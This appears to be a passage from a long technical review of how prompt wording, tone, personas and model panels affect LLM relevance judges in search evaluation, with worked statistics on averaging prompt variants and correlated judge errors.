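All 42 paraphrases came from a single design, whereas *A Human-AI Comparative Analysis of Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Relevance Judgment* (Arabzadeh and Clarke, 2025) compared prompts that different writers wrote independently. Fifteen researchers with publications in information retrieval and fifteen language models each wrote three prompts under the same guidelines: one asking for a yes-or-no label, one for a grade from 0 to 3, and one for the more relevant of two passages. Arabzadeh and Clarke dropped the prompts from three people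 and three models as unusable, leaving 72, with 12 by people and 12 by models for each task.

They ran these prompts on the 2020 and 2021 Deep Learning data with GPT-4o and two small open models, LLaMA 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B. The table gives the average agreement with the human assessors, with the variance in brackets. Agreement is kappa for the binary and graded tasks. For the pairwise task, it is the share of pairs for which the judge picked the passage with the higher human grade in both orders of presentation.

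| Task | Judge | Prompts written by models | Prompts written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | GPT-4o | 0.434 (0.003) | 0.270 (0.098) |
| Binary | LLaMA 3.2 | 0.303 (0.010) | 0.167 (0.041) |
| Binary | Mistral | 0.405 (0.001) | 0.243 (0.051) |
| Graded | GPT-4o | 0.215 (0.001) | 0.215 (0.001) |
| Graded | LLaMA 3.2 | 0.033 (0.002) | 0.102 (0.003) |
| Graded | Mistral | 0.008 (0.004) | 0.004 (0.005) |
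| Pairwise | GPT-4o | 0.849 (0.000) | 0.578 (0.139) |
| Pairwise | LLaMA 3.2 | 0.439 (0.066) | 0.330 (0.073) |
| Pairwise | Mistral | 0.574 (0.014) | 0.442 (0.073) |

Arabzadeh and Clarke's variances don't support their conclusion that graded judgments are the most sensitive to the prompt and binary and pairwise judgments the least. No variance for graded judgments is above 0.005, while the human-written prompts have variances of 0.041 to 0.098 on the binary task and 0.073 to 0.139 on the pairwise task. With human-written prompts, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's kappa was about 0.03 on the graded task and 0.31 on the binary task.

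We can learn little from the low variance in the two open models' kappas on graded labels, because those kappas were so low. Mistral agreed with the assessors about as often as chance would predict, so a bad prompt could hardly lower its agreement. Its grades may still have changed a great deal between prompts, since two different sets of grades can have the same kappa with the human labels. GPT-4o's result on graded labels is more informative, because its average kappa was clearly above zero and hardly depended on the prompt.

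A few prompts that failed completely could explain most of the variance on the pairwise task. If a third of the human-written prompts produced no agreement with GPT-4o and the rest did as well as the model-written ones, the average would be 0.57 and the variance 0.16, close to the reported 0.578 and 0.139. A prompt can score zero on this task because the judge always picks the first passage, which turns every verdict into a tie. The same assumption explains less than half of the variance on the binary task, so some binary prompts must have scored below chance or far above the average for model-written prompts.

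The format of the answer can also cause failures. Some prompts produced full sentences where the script needed a single digit, and Arabzadeh and Clarke had to clean up the output. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) attributes much of the prompt sensitivity in tests of language models to rigid answer matching. When a model judge replaced the matching rules, the correlation between model rankings under different prompts rose from 0.31 to 0.92. That study varied the prompts given to the models being tested, not to the judge, but a script that parses a judge's output incorrectly would cause the same problem.

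The study therefore doesn't show which task is most sensitive to wording. It shows that a prompt written by a qualified person can do far worse than the average prompt. A trial on a few dozen labelled pairs would probably reveal such a problem. Model-written prompts were more consistent, partly because their wording was more similar. Among the graded prompts, UMBRELA's did well with all three judges.

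Arabzadeh and Clarke also describe GPT-4o as the most consistent judge, which is true of its graded judgments. With human-written prompts, however, it had the highest variance of the three judges on both other tasks. Its agreement can fall further when a prompt fails because it is normally higher, at about 85 percent on pairs compared with 57 percent for Mistral.

### Changes in the verdicts themselves

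A new wording can change a judge's grades without changing its overall agreement with human labels, if it adds as many errors as it removes. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, avoided this problem by comparing each judge with itself. They gave 25 judges each item under two wordings. They also repeated each wording unchanged and subtracted the agreement between repeats from the agreement between wordings, because judges sometimes change their verdict even when the prompt stays the same.

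When the task was to choose the more relevant of two TREC-COVID passages, rewording the prompt reduced agreement by an average of 3.4 percentage points. This is a small effect, but the pairs were easy, since human assessors had graded one passage fully relevant and the other not relevant. Rewording would probably have a larger effect on closer pairs.

The average loss in consistency was much larger, at 18.1 points, when judges rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same rating 99.8 percent of the time when the prompt was repeated, but 79.2 percent when it was reworded. Most changed ratings moved by a single point. When Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced the ratings to high or low, the average loss fell to 7.4 points, so more than half of the effect came from having five ratings to choose from.

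This is better evidence that graded labels are sensitive to wording, although judging summary coherence is a different task from judging relevance. It is also consistent with GPT-4o's steady graded kappa, because many grades can move by one point without changing overall agreement with the assessors.

### Rude and polite prompts

In *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?*, Zhang and Li (2026) varied the politeness of the prompt, which should have no bearing on relevance. They kept UMBRELA's rubric identical and changed only the text around it, using three paraphrases of each of five politeness levels, for 15 versions in total. The rudest level included "Don't waste my time with explanations", and the most deferential told the model how grateful the writer would be.

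Eight recent models graded query-passage pairs from a set of 3,498 in the 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning data. The three flagship models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) graded only 40 percent of the set. Weighted kappa measures agreement, with partial credit for grades that are close but not identical.

| Judge | Kappa, neutral tone | Change, rudest | Change, most deferential |
|---|---|---|---|
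| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.430 | +0.054 | +0.053 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.327 | +0.006 | −0.003 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.434 | −0.001 | −0.010 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0.486 | −0.008 | −0.004 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.441 | +0.013 | −0.047 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.374 | +0.001 | −0.008 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.497 | +0.011 | −0.012 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.445 | −0.023 | −0.006 |

Only DeepSeek's agreement with the human assessors (kappa) rose clearly with both the rudest and the most deferential prompts. With a neutral prompt, its average grade was 0.54 above the human average. Both extremes made it grade more strictly, which brought it closer to the assessors. If the assessors had been more lenient than the model, the same shift would have lowered kappa.

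Zhang and Li then tested the strictness explanation on seven judges, leaving out Gemini 3.1 Pro, which they reported separately because it reasons before answering. On half of the queries, they measured whether each tone moved a judge's average grade towards the human average or away from it. On the other half, they measured the change in kappa. Moves towards the human average tended to go with increases in kappa, with a correlation of 0.68. This supports the strictness explanation but doesn't prove it, because the rude prompts also discouraged judges from giving explanations, which may have had its own effect.

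The largest effect came from one of the three most deferential paraphrases, which cut Gemini 3.5 Flash's kappa from 0.45 to 0.27. This had little to do with tone, since a politeness classifier gave all three the same score. The 0.18 drop is nearly as large as the whole range across the 42 paraphrases in the GPT-4 test. One particular wording can therefore still sharply lower a recent model's kappa, even if most wordings give similar results.

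Tone had less effect on ranking quality. NDCG at 10 changed by at most 0.011 on average for any combination of judge and tone. The ranking under each tone had an average tau of 0.74 to 0.95 with the neutral-tone ranking, so some results changed places. These figures don't measure changes in the order of submitted search systems, so the study can't show whether tone would change which system ranks first.

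The two largest changes were in cheaper models, but GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.7-Plus were about as steady as the flagships, so the results don't show that stronger models are steadier. Gemini 3.1 Pro used more than twice as many reasoning tokens with rude prompts as with neutral ones, and it agreed least with the assessors when the prompts were rude.

### Judges with an assigned persona

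Giving the judge a role changes the prompt more than paraphrasing it does. *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation* tested six models on UMBRELA's prompt with and without an assigned role. The roles were a person suited to the query, an expert in its field, a person with no connection to it, a checker of evidence, and a professional search rater. The first three roles each had two versions, taken from different collections of personas, for eight personas in total. The models graded short summaries instead of full passages, using the 2020 Deep Learning data and the 2024 retrieval-augmented generation data.

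The study ranked the submitted systems by NDCG at 10, so it tests the order of systems directly. The table shows how closely each model's order matched the human order in 2020, and how many places a system moved on average when the model had a persona.

| Judge | Tau without persona, 2020 | Tau with personas, 2020 | Average places moved, 2020 | Average places moved, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.90 | 0.63 to 0.85 | 5.19 | 4.17 |
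| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.90 | 0.81 to 0.93 | 2.15 | 2.01 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.87 to 0.95 | 1.56 | 1.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.93 | 0.93 to 0.95 | 1.10 | 0.99 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.94 | 0.92 to 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 0.93 | 0.91 to 0.95 | 0.80 | 2.21 |

Personas barely changed the overall order of the systems for most of the judges, but they made LLaMA-3.1-8B much less reliable. With that model, one of the 59 systems in the 2020 data moved 32 places.

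A change to the prompt can make GPT-4o's labels agree less with human labels while its order of systems agrees more with the human order. For a 2024 query about whether teachers should notify parents of state testing, one of the unrelated personas was a designer of nightclub interiors. Across the 2024 queries, unrelated personas from the same collection lowered GPT-4o's weighted kappa by an average of 0.08, but tau for its order of systems rose from 0.90 to 0.94.

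A high tau can also hide changes among the best systems. The study used a second measure, rank-biased overlap, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to the top of the order. On the 2020 data, GPT-4o's overlap with the human order ranged from 0.56 to 0.88 depending on the persona, although tau never fell below 0.87. An experimenter choosing between the leading systems should therefore check them separately.

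Larger models were steadier than smaller ones within the LLaMA and Qwen families, but GPT-4o was less steady than GPT-4o-mini on both datasets. All eight personas lowered GPT-4o's kappa, by 0.04 to 0.08 on the 2020 dataset and by 0.07 to 0.12 on the 2024 dataset. GPT-4o-mini's average never changed by more than 0.013. Some of these changes were reasonable responses to the instructions. For example, the evidence checker's prompt included an instruction to penalise unsupported claims, which UMBRELA's scale doesn't do.

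*Judging with Personality and Confidence* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gave five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-v3, personalities instead of jobs. The prompts described high or low levels of five personality traits. The low-agreeableness prompt told the model to be sceptical and blunt and to point out flaws. It raised kappa by 0.007 to 0.048 in all 24 combinations of model, dataset and grading prompt.

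Chen and colleagues suggest that the disagreeable persona makes the model stricter about calling a passage relevant, which would offset a tendency to say yes. This matches the explanation for DeepSeek in the tone study. Chen and colleagues didn't measure whether the order of systems improved, so the gain could come entirely from strictness.

The weakest model, Llama-3-8B, was again the most sensitive. On the 2020 data, with the simpler of two grading prompts, its kappa ranged from about 0 to 0.14 across the personalities, while DeepSeek-v3's ranged only from 0.29 to 0.32.

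### Whether larger and newer judges are steadier

The persona studies suggest that very small models are a poor choice, but size is not a dependable guide among larger ones. Bellibatlu and colleagues compared three sizes of Qwen 3 on the TREC-COVID pairs. Rewording the prompt lowered agreement by 3.2 points for the 8-billion-parameter model, 0.4 for the 14-billion model and 3.6 for the 32-billion model. Among the 16 judges with reliable results on all four tasks, Gemini 3.7 Flash was the steadiest and Llama 4 Scout the least steady, though both are recent.

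Updating the judge model can even make it more sensitive to the prompt's wording. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) compares Mistral 3.2 with its predecessor on a scoring task outside search. With the original rubric, the newer model gave the same score to 90 percent of the 48 test items. Paraphrasing the rubric reduced that share to between 50 and 73 percent. The older model's scores were well spread out under both wordings. A team that changes models therefore needs to retest its prompt, even if it worked with the old model.

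A judge's grades can also stay the same across different wordings because the rubric has too little effect on them. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model rewrote the criteria for 1,000 health conversations to mean the opposite, so every verdict should have flipped. Only 17 percent flipped for one set of answers and 32 percent for another. Some of the rewritten criteria may not have been true opposites, but so few reversals suggest that the criteria often didn't affect the verdict. Tests with paraphrases that keep the meaning can't detect this fault, so experimenters also need to test edits that should change the grade, like those for the paracetamol rubric.

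## Averaging over several prompts or several models

A single prompt gives only one of the results that different wordings would produce. Arabzadeh and Clarke found no prompt that did best with every model, so a wording that works well with one model may fail with another. A common remedy is to grade the same documents with several wordings or several models and average the results. Averaging can't remove an error that all the judges share, whether they are people or models, and model judges share many of their errors.

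### A procedure for averaging over prompts

1. Write three to five prompt variants that keep the criteria and change the wording.
2. Run every variant on the same documents, and leave the grade blank if the output is unreadable.
3. Compare how strict the variants are, and bring their scales into line.
4. Combine the results.
5. Report the combined result together with the result from each variant.

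The first step needs a rule for what may change. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) requires all variants to have the same rubric, inserted content, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring method. One of Messing's prompts for a multiple-choice test broke this rule by omitting the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses stopped before giving an answer. Messing excluded that prompt. Counting the incomplete responses as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts from about 3 percent to 70 percent.

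Prompt variants that read alike may still produce different grades. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) had a language model write four paraphrases of each judging prompt. People then rated how far each pair of prompts asked for the same task, and the average rating was 76 out of 100. But pairs that a text-similarity model scored as closer in meaning did not produce more similar verdicts (correlation −0.11).

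The third step matters because judges differ in strictness. In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), three models checked statements about answers to questions on office documents. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both passed the same statement in 53 percent of cases, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude did so in 41 percent. Prompt variants can also differ in strictness.

If every variant grades every document, a constant difference in strictness does little harm because it shifts every document's mean equally. But if a grade is missing, the document's mean depends partly on which variant failed. Suppose a strict variant gives a document a 1 and two more lenient variants each give it a 2. The mean is 1.67, but if the strict variant's output is unreadable, the mean rises to 2. To prevent this, the experimenter can subtract each variant's average grade over the whole pool from its grades and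 add back the average over all variants. The averages must cover the whole pool because correcting each system's documents separately would erase the differences between systems.

When judges use different scales, the experimenter has to convert their scores before averaging them. Otherwise, a judge that scores from 0 to 100 would dominate one that grades from 0 to 3. One way to convert them is to choose cutoffs on the longer scale so that both judges put the same share of the pool in each grade. The judges are then equally strict, but their grades may still be wrong.

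### Combining grades, metric scores or ranks

The experimenter can combine the variants' grades for each document, the metric scores computed from each variant's grades, or the systems' ranks under each variant. These choices can lead to different conclusions. The table shows two documents graded by three variants, where a grade of 2 or above counts as relevant.

| Method | Document graded 2, 2, 1 | Document graded 3, 1, 1 |
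|---|---|---|
| Mean grade | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Majority grade | 2 | 1 |
| Share of variants that count it as relevant | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Taking the mean gives both documents the same result. Both fall below the cutoff of 2, or both reach it if a script rounds the mean first. A majority vote accepts only the first document. Computing precision under each variant and then averaging the three scores gives each document partial credit, as the last row shows.

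For DCG with linear gains, averaging the grades and averaging the scores give the same result, because DCG is a weighted sum of the grades. With exponential gains, the two results differ. The second document has a gain of 2.17 if the script averages the grades first, but 3 if it averages the gains (7, 1 and 1). The two results also differ for NDCG, because each variant has its own ideal order.

Ranks discard the size of the gaps between systems. Suppose two systems have these NDCG scores:

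| System | Variant 1 | Variant 2 | Variant 3 | Mean score | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 1.33 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 1.67 |

System A wins on mean rank and system B on mean score. The mean score is the better guide if the third variant's scores reflect a real weakness in A that the other variants didn't detect. If those scores instead result from a misreading of A's output format, using ranks limits the effect of that error. Ranks also let an experimenter combine judges whose scores have no common scale, such as a graded judge and a pairwise one. It is better to publish the whole table than only the last two columns, so that readers can see that A's narrow wins depend on the prompt's wording.

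Averaging may improve grades more than the order of systems. Gienapp and colleagues ran the same models with two relevance prompts. The prompts differed by up to 0.15 in their agreement with human labels, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa, but neither was consistently better at ordering systems. The researchers attribute the difference in agreement to where each prompt set the threshold for relevance.

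Majority voting needs a rule for ties. With three variants and four grades, a tie occurs only when all three grades differ, as in 0, 2 and 3. A script can then pick one at random, take the highest or lowest, or average them to get 1.67. The mean needs no such rule and produces fewer equal scores, which helps when sorting documents by grade. However, a single outlying grade can shift the mean, so grades of 0, 0 and 3 average to 1, while a majority vote gives 0.

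### What averaging removes

The benefit of averaging depends on how much the variants' errors have in common. Suppose each variant's error on a document has variance *s*², and the errors of any two variants have correlation *r*. The variance of the mean of *k* errors contains *k* variances and *k*(*k* − 1) covariances, each equal to *rs*²:

$$\text{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{k s^2 + k(k-1) r s^2}{k^2} = s^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{k}\right)$$

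The second term shrinks as *k* grows, but the first does not change. The table gives the standard error, the square root of this variance, when *s* is 0.5 grades.

| Number of variants | Errors correlate at 0.2 | Errors correlate at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| No limit | 0.22 | 0.39 |

With a correlation of 0.6, averaging five variants reduces the standard error by less than a fifth, and adding more cannot bring it below 0.39. Three variants already achieve most of the possible reduction.

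The formula covers only errors that vary around zero. If every variant also grades 0.3 too high on average, averaging does not remove that bias. The typical total error, the square root of bias squared plus variance, falls from 0.58 with one variant to 0.51 with five, and does not fall below 0.49 however many variants are added. The variants may agree closely on grades that are too high.

The same reasoning explains why grading more documents can't replace using more variants. In simplified form, Messing's formula for the variance of an average score from one judge model is

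$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{V} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}\times\text{prompt}}}{NV} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{NVR}$$

for *N* items, *V* wordings and *R* repeats of each call. The second term is the effect that a wording has on all items at once, and only more wordings reduce it. With data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of chatbot answers, Messing calculated 95 percent confidence intervals from one judge and one prompt. With 2,000 matches, only 78 percent of these intervals contained the average over all the judges and prompts tested. More matches had made the intervals narrower, but they still centred on the result for one particular setup.

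A comparison of two search systems is less prone to this problem. Averaging over prompt wordings improves the comparison only when some wordings favour one system, as the uneven wording in the earlier example does.

### The JudgeBlender experiment

*JudgeBlender* (Rahmani, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct test on search results. It used Llama-3-8B with three prompts that differ in design as well as wording: the Bing template, a prompt with separate criteria, and a two-step prompt for a yes or no and then a grade. The data came from the LLMJudge challenge, whose 25 test queries have 4,423 graded passages. The table gives kappa, as well as tau for NDCG at 10 and for mean average precision, which is higher when relevant documents are ranked early.

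| Judge | Kappa | Tau, NDCG at 10 | Tau, mean average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing prompt | 0.047 | 0.904 | 0.888 |
| Criteria prompt | 0.174 | 0.913 | 0.883 |
| Two-step prompt | 0.237 | 0.914 | 0.876 |
| Mean of the three | 0.238 | 0.922 | 0.905 |
| Majority, average of ties | 0.240 | 0.953 | 0.897 |
| Majority, random choice in ties | 0.244 | 0.931 | 0.893 |
| Majority, highest grade in ties | 0.222 | 0.909 | 0.897 |
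| Majority, lowest grade in ties | 0.202 | 0.909 | 0.884 |

Combining the prompts barely improved kappa over the best single prompt, but the best combination raised tau for NDCG from 0.914 to 0.953. That gain depended on the rule for breaking ties, and taking the highest or lowest tied grade did slightly worse than two of the three single prompts. The plain mean did best on mean average precision, so no rule was best on every measure.

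The differences in tau come from very few pairs of systems. The reported values are consistent with a comparison of about 464 pairs, so reversing one pair changes tau by about 0.004. By that estimate, the best combination put 11 pairs in the wrong order and the best single prompt put 20. Farzi and Dietz's four-criteria judge, which also uses Llama-3-8B, had reached 0.948 on the same data, or 12 wrong pairs. Combining three prompts therefore ordered only one more pair correctly than the best published single method with that model.

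Rahmani and colleagues also combined three small models, giving Mistral 7B the criteria prompt, Gemma 7B the Bing prompt and Llama-3-8B the two-step prompt. Tau for NDCG was 0.927, 0.944 and 0.935 for the single judges and 0.961 for the best combination. Combining the models raised the highest kappa from 0.245 to 0.262. But for mean average precision, Gemma alone had a tau of 0.907, and no combination exceeded 0.905. Since each model had its own prompt, the experiment can't separate the benefit of using different models from that of using different prompts.

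Llama-3-8B with the two-step prompt has a tau of 0.914 in one experiment and 0.935 in the other. Rahmani and colleagues don't explain the difference, which is more than half the gain from combining prompts. The results are encouraging, but they come from only 25 queries in one collection, so they can't show which rule is best or how large a gain to expect elsewhere.

Combining prompts also pulled grades away from the top of the scale. Of the 377 passages that human assessors graded 3, the best prompt combination gave a 3 to only 37. It still gave a 2 or 3 to 389 of the 2,005 passages that the assessors had graded 0. This combination orders systems well, but it would be of little help to an experimenter who needs accurate counts of perfect or useless results.

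### How much a panel of models adds

A panel of different models ought to have less in common than several prompts for one model. Researchers measure this with the number of effective votes, which comes from the same variance formula:

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

The effective number of judges is the number of independent judges whose average would have the same variance as the average of the variants. If the errors of five variants correlate at *r* = 0.6, the effective number is about 1.5. It stays below 1/*r*, or about 1.7, however many variants are averaged.

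In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority label of 100 people as the correct answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so nine models were worth only 2.2 independent votes, and five were worth 2.0. On the main dataset, the models' majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time and the best single model 71.8 percent. On two other datasets, the best model beat the majority vote by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Weighting the votes by each model's accuracy, or estimating each model's error rates, recovered at most 11 percent of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

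Stronger models can share even more errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had several panels choose the better chatbot answer in each of the same 400 pairs.

| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Correlation of errors | Effective votes | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
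| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier models and the five open ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three frontier models came from different companies, yet their errors overlapped more than those of the three Gemini models. Adding weak models raised the number of effective votes but made the majority vote less accurate than that of the three frontier models alone. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3 percent against 68.0. The number of effective votes is therefore a poor basis for choosing a panel without also checking its accuracy.

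Some of the errors the judges share may be mistakes in the human labels. If 3 of every 100 labels are wrong, three judges with 92 percent accuracy could all answer those 3 items correctly and be marked wrong, which would account for 3 of each judge's 8 apparent errors. Kohli's results also come from ambiguous sentences on which people often disagree. Neither study used search results, where the judges' errors could be more or less correlated.

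Hossain and colleagues also tested whether changing the prompt makes errors more independent. Their full panel used each of the five open models with two prompt styles, one asking for a direct choice and the other for separate ratings. Errors were no more correlated between judges with the same style than between judges with different styles.

Choosing panel members for their differences can help a little. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 models were worth only about two effective votes on sentence-inference tasks like Kohli's. They then replaced one or two members in panels of the five or seven most accurate models. The removed models ranked in the top six for accuracy, and their replacements between 15th and 32nd. Panel accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points because the removed models had mostly repeated the others' votes. Finding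 these swaps required human labels.

Correlated votes also affect significance tests. On one part of their data, Hossain and colleagues drew many samples of 100 pairs and tested whether the judges favoured one side. In 28 percent of samples, a test that counted every vote as a separate observation found a significant difference, but a test that counted each pair once did not. An experimenter comparing search systems should therefore average the judges' grades for each query first and then test the difference across queries, so that fifty queries graded by ten judges count as fifty observations.

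### Simulated raters and repeated calls

Asking one model to imagine several raters in a single answer takes fewer calls than running several prompts or models. In the Bing experiments by Thomas and colleagues, taking the mean of five imagined scores lowered kappa by 0.13 on average. Kappa fell from 0.38 to 0.22 for the plain template and from 0.64 to 0.50 for the best one. The model writes the five scores one after another, so each score can influence the next. High correlation between the scores explains why averaging them would bring little benefit, but not why kappa fell, so the request for five raters must also have changed how GPT-4 graded.

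The harm from the imagined raters depended on the measure. The template with all five features, including the imagined raters, had the smallest average error in the experiment, 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.17 for the template with the best kappa. Experimenters could retest the method with a current model, but they should not count the imagined raters as separate judges.

When each score comes from a separate call with the same prompt, one score can't influence the next. In *Batched Self-Consistency Improves LLM Relevance Assessment and Ranking*, Korikov, Du and colleagues (2025) used UMBRELA's scale and averaged up to 15 grades per passage, with the models set to vary their answers. They measured how well the scores separated relevant from non-relevant passages, using the area under the precision-recall curve, where 100 percent is perfect. The results below are for the 2019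 Deep Learning queries, with 30 passages per query.

| Judge and format | One grade per passage | Mean of 15 grades |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one passage per call | 39% | 52% |
| GPT-4o, all 30 passages in a new order each time | 37% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 3, one passage per call | 27% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 3, all 30 passages in a new order each time | 24% | 41% |

Shuffled batches gained more from averaging, probably because each call placed a passage among different ones and so produced more varied errors. They also needed fewer calls. Grading 30 passages 15 times takes 15 calls in batches of 30, compared with 450 calls for single passages. Batches of 90 worked less well because the models became much worse at recognising relevant passages late in the batch.

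Part of the improvement comes from breaking ties. A single grade can take only four values, but the mean of 15 grades can fall between them, so it separates passages that would otherwise tie. The measure depends only on the order of the scores, so it can't show whether the grades became less generous.

Averaging the grades from repeated calls with the same prompt reduces random variation but doesn't remove the effect of the prompt's wording. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) likewise found that when one judge voted repeatedly on whether an answer met a requirement, more votes couldn't correct errors that the judge made every time. If a model returns the same grade on nearly every call, repeating the prompt wastes money.

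### Averaging over the model's grade probabilities

A single call can contain more information than the grade it returns. Before a language model writes a grade, it calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, including "0", "1", "2" and "3". Normally the script keeps only the grade that the model writes. It can instead calculate the expected grade:

$$\text{expected grade} = \sum_{g=0}^{3} p_g \, g$$

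Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.05, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.20 to grades 0 to 3 for one passage, and 0.02, 0.08, 0.50 and 0.40 for another. The most likely grade is 2 for both, but the expected grades are 1.80 and 2.28. *Beyond Yes and No* (2023) used the probabilities of graded labels to rank documents, and *Multimodal Item Scoring for Natural Language Recommendation via Gaussian Process Regression* (2025) applied the expected-grade formula to UMBRELA's prompt.

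The best comparison comes from chatbot answers. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested four models and found that the mean score, weighted by the probability of each possible score, predicted human preferences more accurately than the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons. When GPT-4o scored answers one at a time without first writing an explanation, using the mean raised accuracy on one benchmark from 84 to 88 percent. The most likely scores were tied for 17 percent of the pairs of answers, and the mean could still be used to choose between them.

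Written reasoning reduces this advantage. When GPT-4o explained itself before scoring, the standard deviation of its score distribution fell from 0.10 to 0.04 of the scale, so the mean moved closer to the most likely score. Scoring without an explanation was more accurate in 30 of the 40 comparisons that used the mean of numerical scores. These models are now old, and the result may not hold for models that reason at length by default.

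The method requires no extra calls, but it needs software that reports the probabilities. It also reflects only one model's uncertainty under one prompt. If the model gives the wrong grade a probability of 0.97, the expected grade will be almost as far off as that wrong grade.

### How many variants are worth paying for

Five prompts cost five times as much as one, but recent tests suggest that the gain can be worth the cost when the judge uses a scale with several grades. Subasic and colleagues combined the scores from five paraphrases of a prompt, using models including GPT-4o and Kimi-K2.5. The table shows correlations with human scores on three datasets, none of them from search.

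| Method | Upheld | Topical-Chat | LLM-Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single prompt | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Most common score | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Mean | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Score chosen by more than half of the prompts | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| The same, with the mean where no score has a majority | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

Subasic and colleagues favour the fourth method, but it leaves out items on which the prompts disagree. On scales with more than two values, it left out 41 percent of items, probably the hardest ones, and a search evaluation can't discard that many documents. Among the methods that score every item, the plain mean did best on two of the three datasets and beat the best single prompt on all three.

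To make fewer model calls, Subasic and colleagues trained a small model to predict when the first prompt's score would match the majority, and ran the other prompts only when it predicted a mismatch. This cut the average number of calls from five to about two, and 86 percent of the decisions matched those of the full procedure. Training the small model took about 370,000 examples, so the method is better suited to a company that grades documents continuously than to a single experiment. A simpler way to reduce calls is to use one prompt for yes-or-no judgments, where the first prompt matched the consensus 95 percent of the time.

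Whether to add prompts or models depends on the task. For safety ratings of chatbot answers, Messing found that the choice of judge model accounted for 44 percent of the variance in the average score, while prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5 percent. Using three prompts with each of three judges cut the standard error by 49 percent at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, each repeated eight times, cut it by only another 5 percent at 120 times the original cost.

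Wording mattered more on the Chatbot Arena data. Messing estimated how many rating points a developer could gain by submitting 27 versions of a model and publishing only the best score. The gain was 56 points with one judge and one prompt, 46 with either five prompts or three judges, and 32 with both. Averaging all 15 prompt-judge combinations raised agreement with individual human votes from 67.0 to 72.5 percent when judges rated each answer, but only from 68.3 to 69.6 percent when they compared the answers directly.

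None of these results shows that five different prompts beat five calls with the same prompt. Subasic and colleagues say their gains may come partly from repeated judging. Extra calls are more useful for some documents than others, and *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) proposes making the extra calls where a judge's scores vary most.

An experimenter can estimate how much more variants would help by running five variants on a few hundred documents with human labels and putting the measured *s* and *r* into the variance formula. If the errors correlate at 0.6, going from three variants to five lowers the standard error only from 0.43 to 0.41, so the money is better spent on more queries. If they correlate at 0.2, the standard error falls from 0.34 to 0.30, which may be worth the cost.

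It takes more variants to estimate the spread of scores reliably than to reduce error by averaging. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) warns that three wordings of a prompt give only an imprecise estimate of how much wording matters. If the scores from different wordings follow a normal distribution, the 95 percent interval for their true standard deviation runs from about 0.5 to 6 times the measured value with three wordings, and from 0.6 to 2.9 times with five.

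## How closely model judges agree with human assessors

The largest public test of a model judge took place in TREC's 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation. NIST ran its usual human grading alongside the model judge UMBRELA, so Upadhyay and colleagues could compare the two on new queries and current systems. Most earlier tests had regraded old collections, whose published labels a model might have seen in training.

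### The TREC 2024 experiment

Nineteen teams submitted 77 runs for 301 topics. The topics were unedited queries from recent Bing search logs, such as "how bad did the vietnam war devastate the economy in 1968". Each system searched 113.5 million short passages, and the organisers pooled the top 20 from each run.

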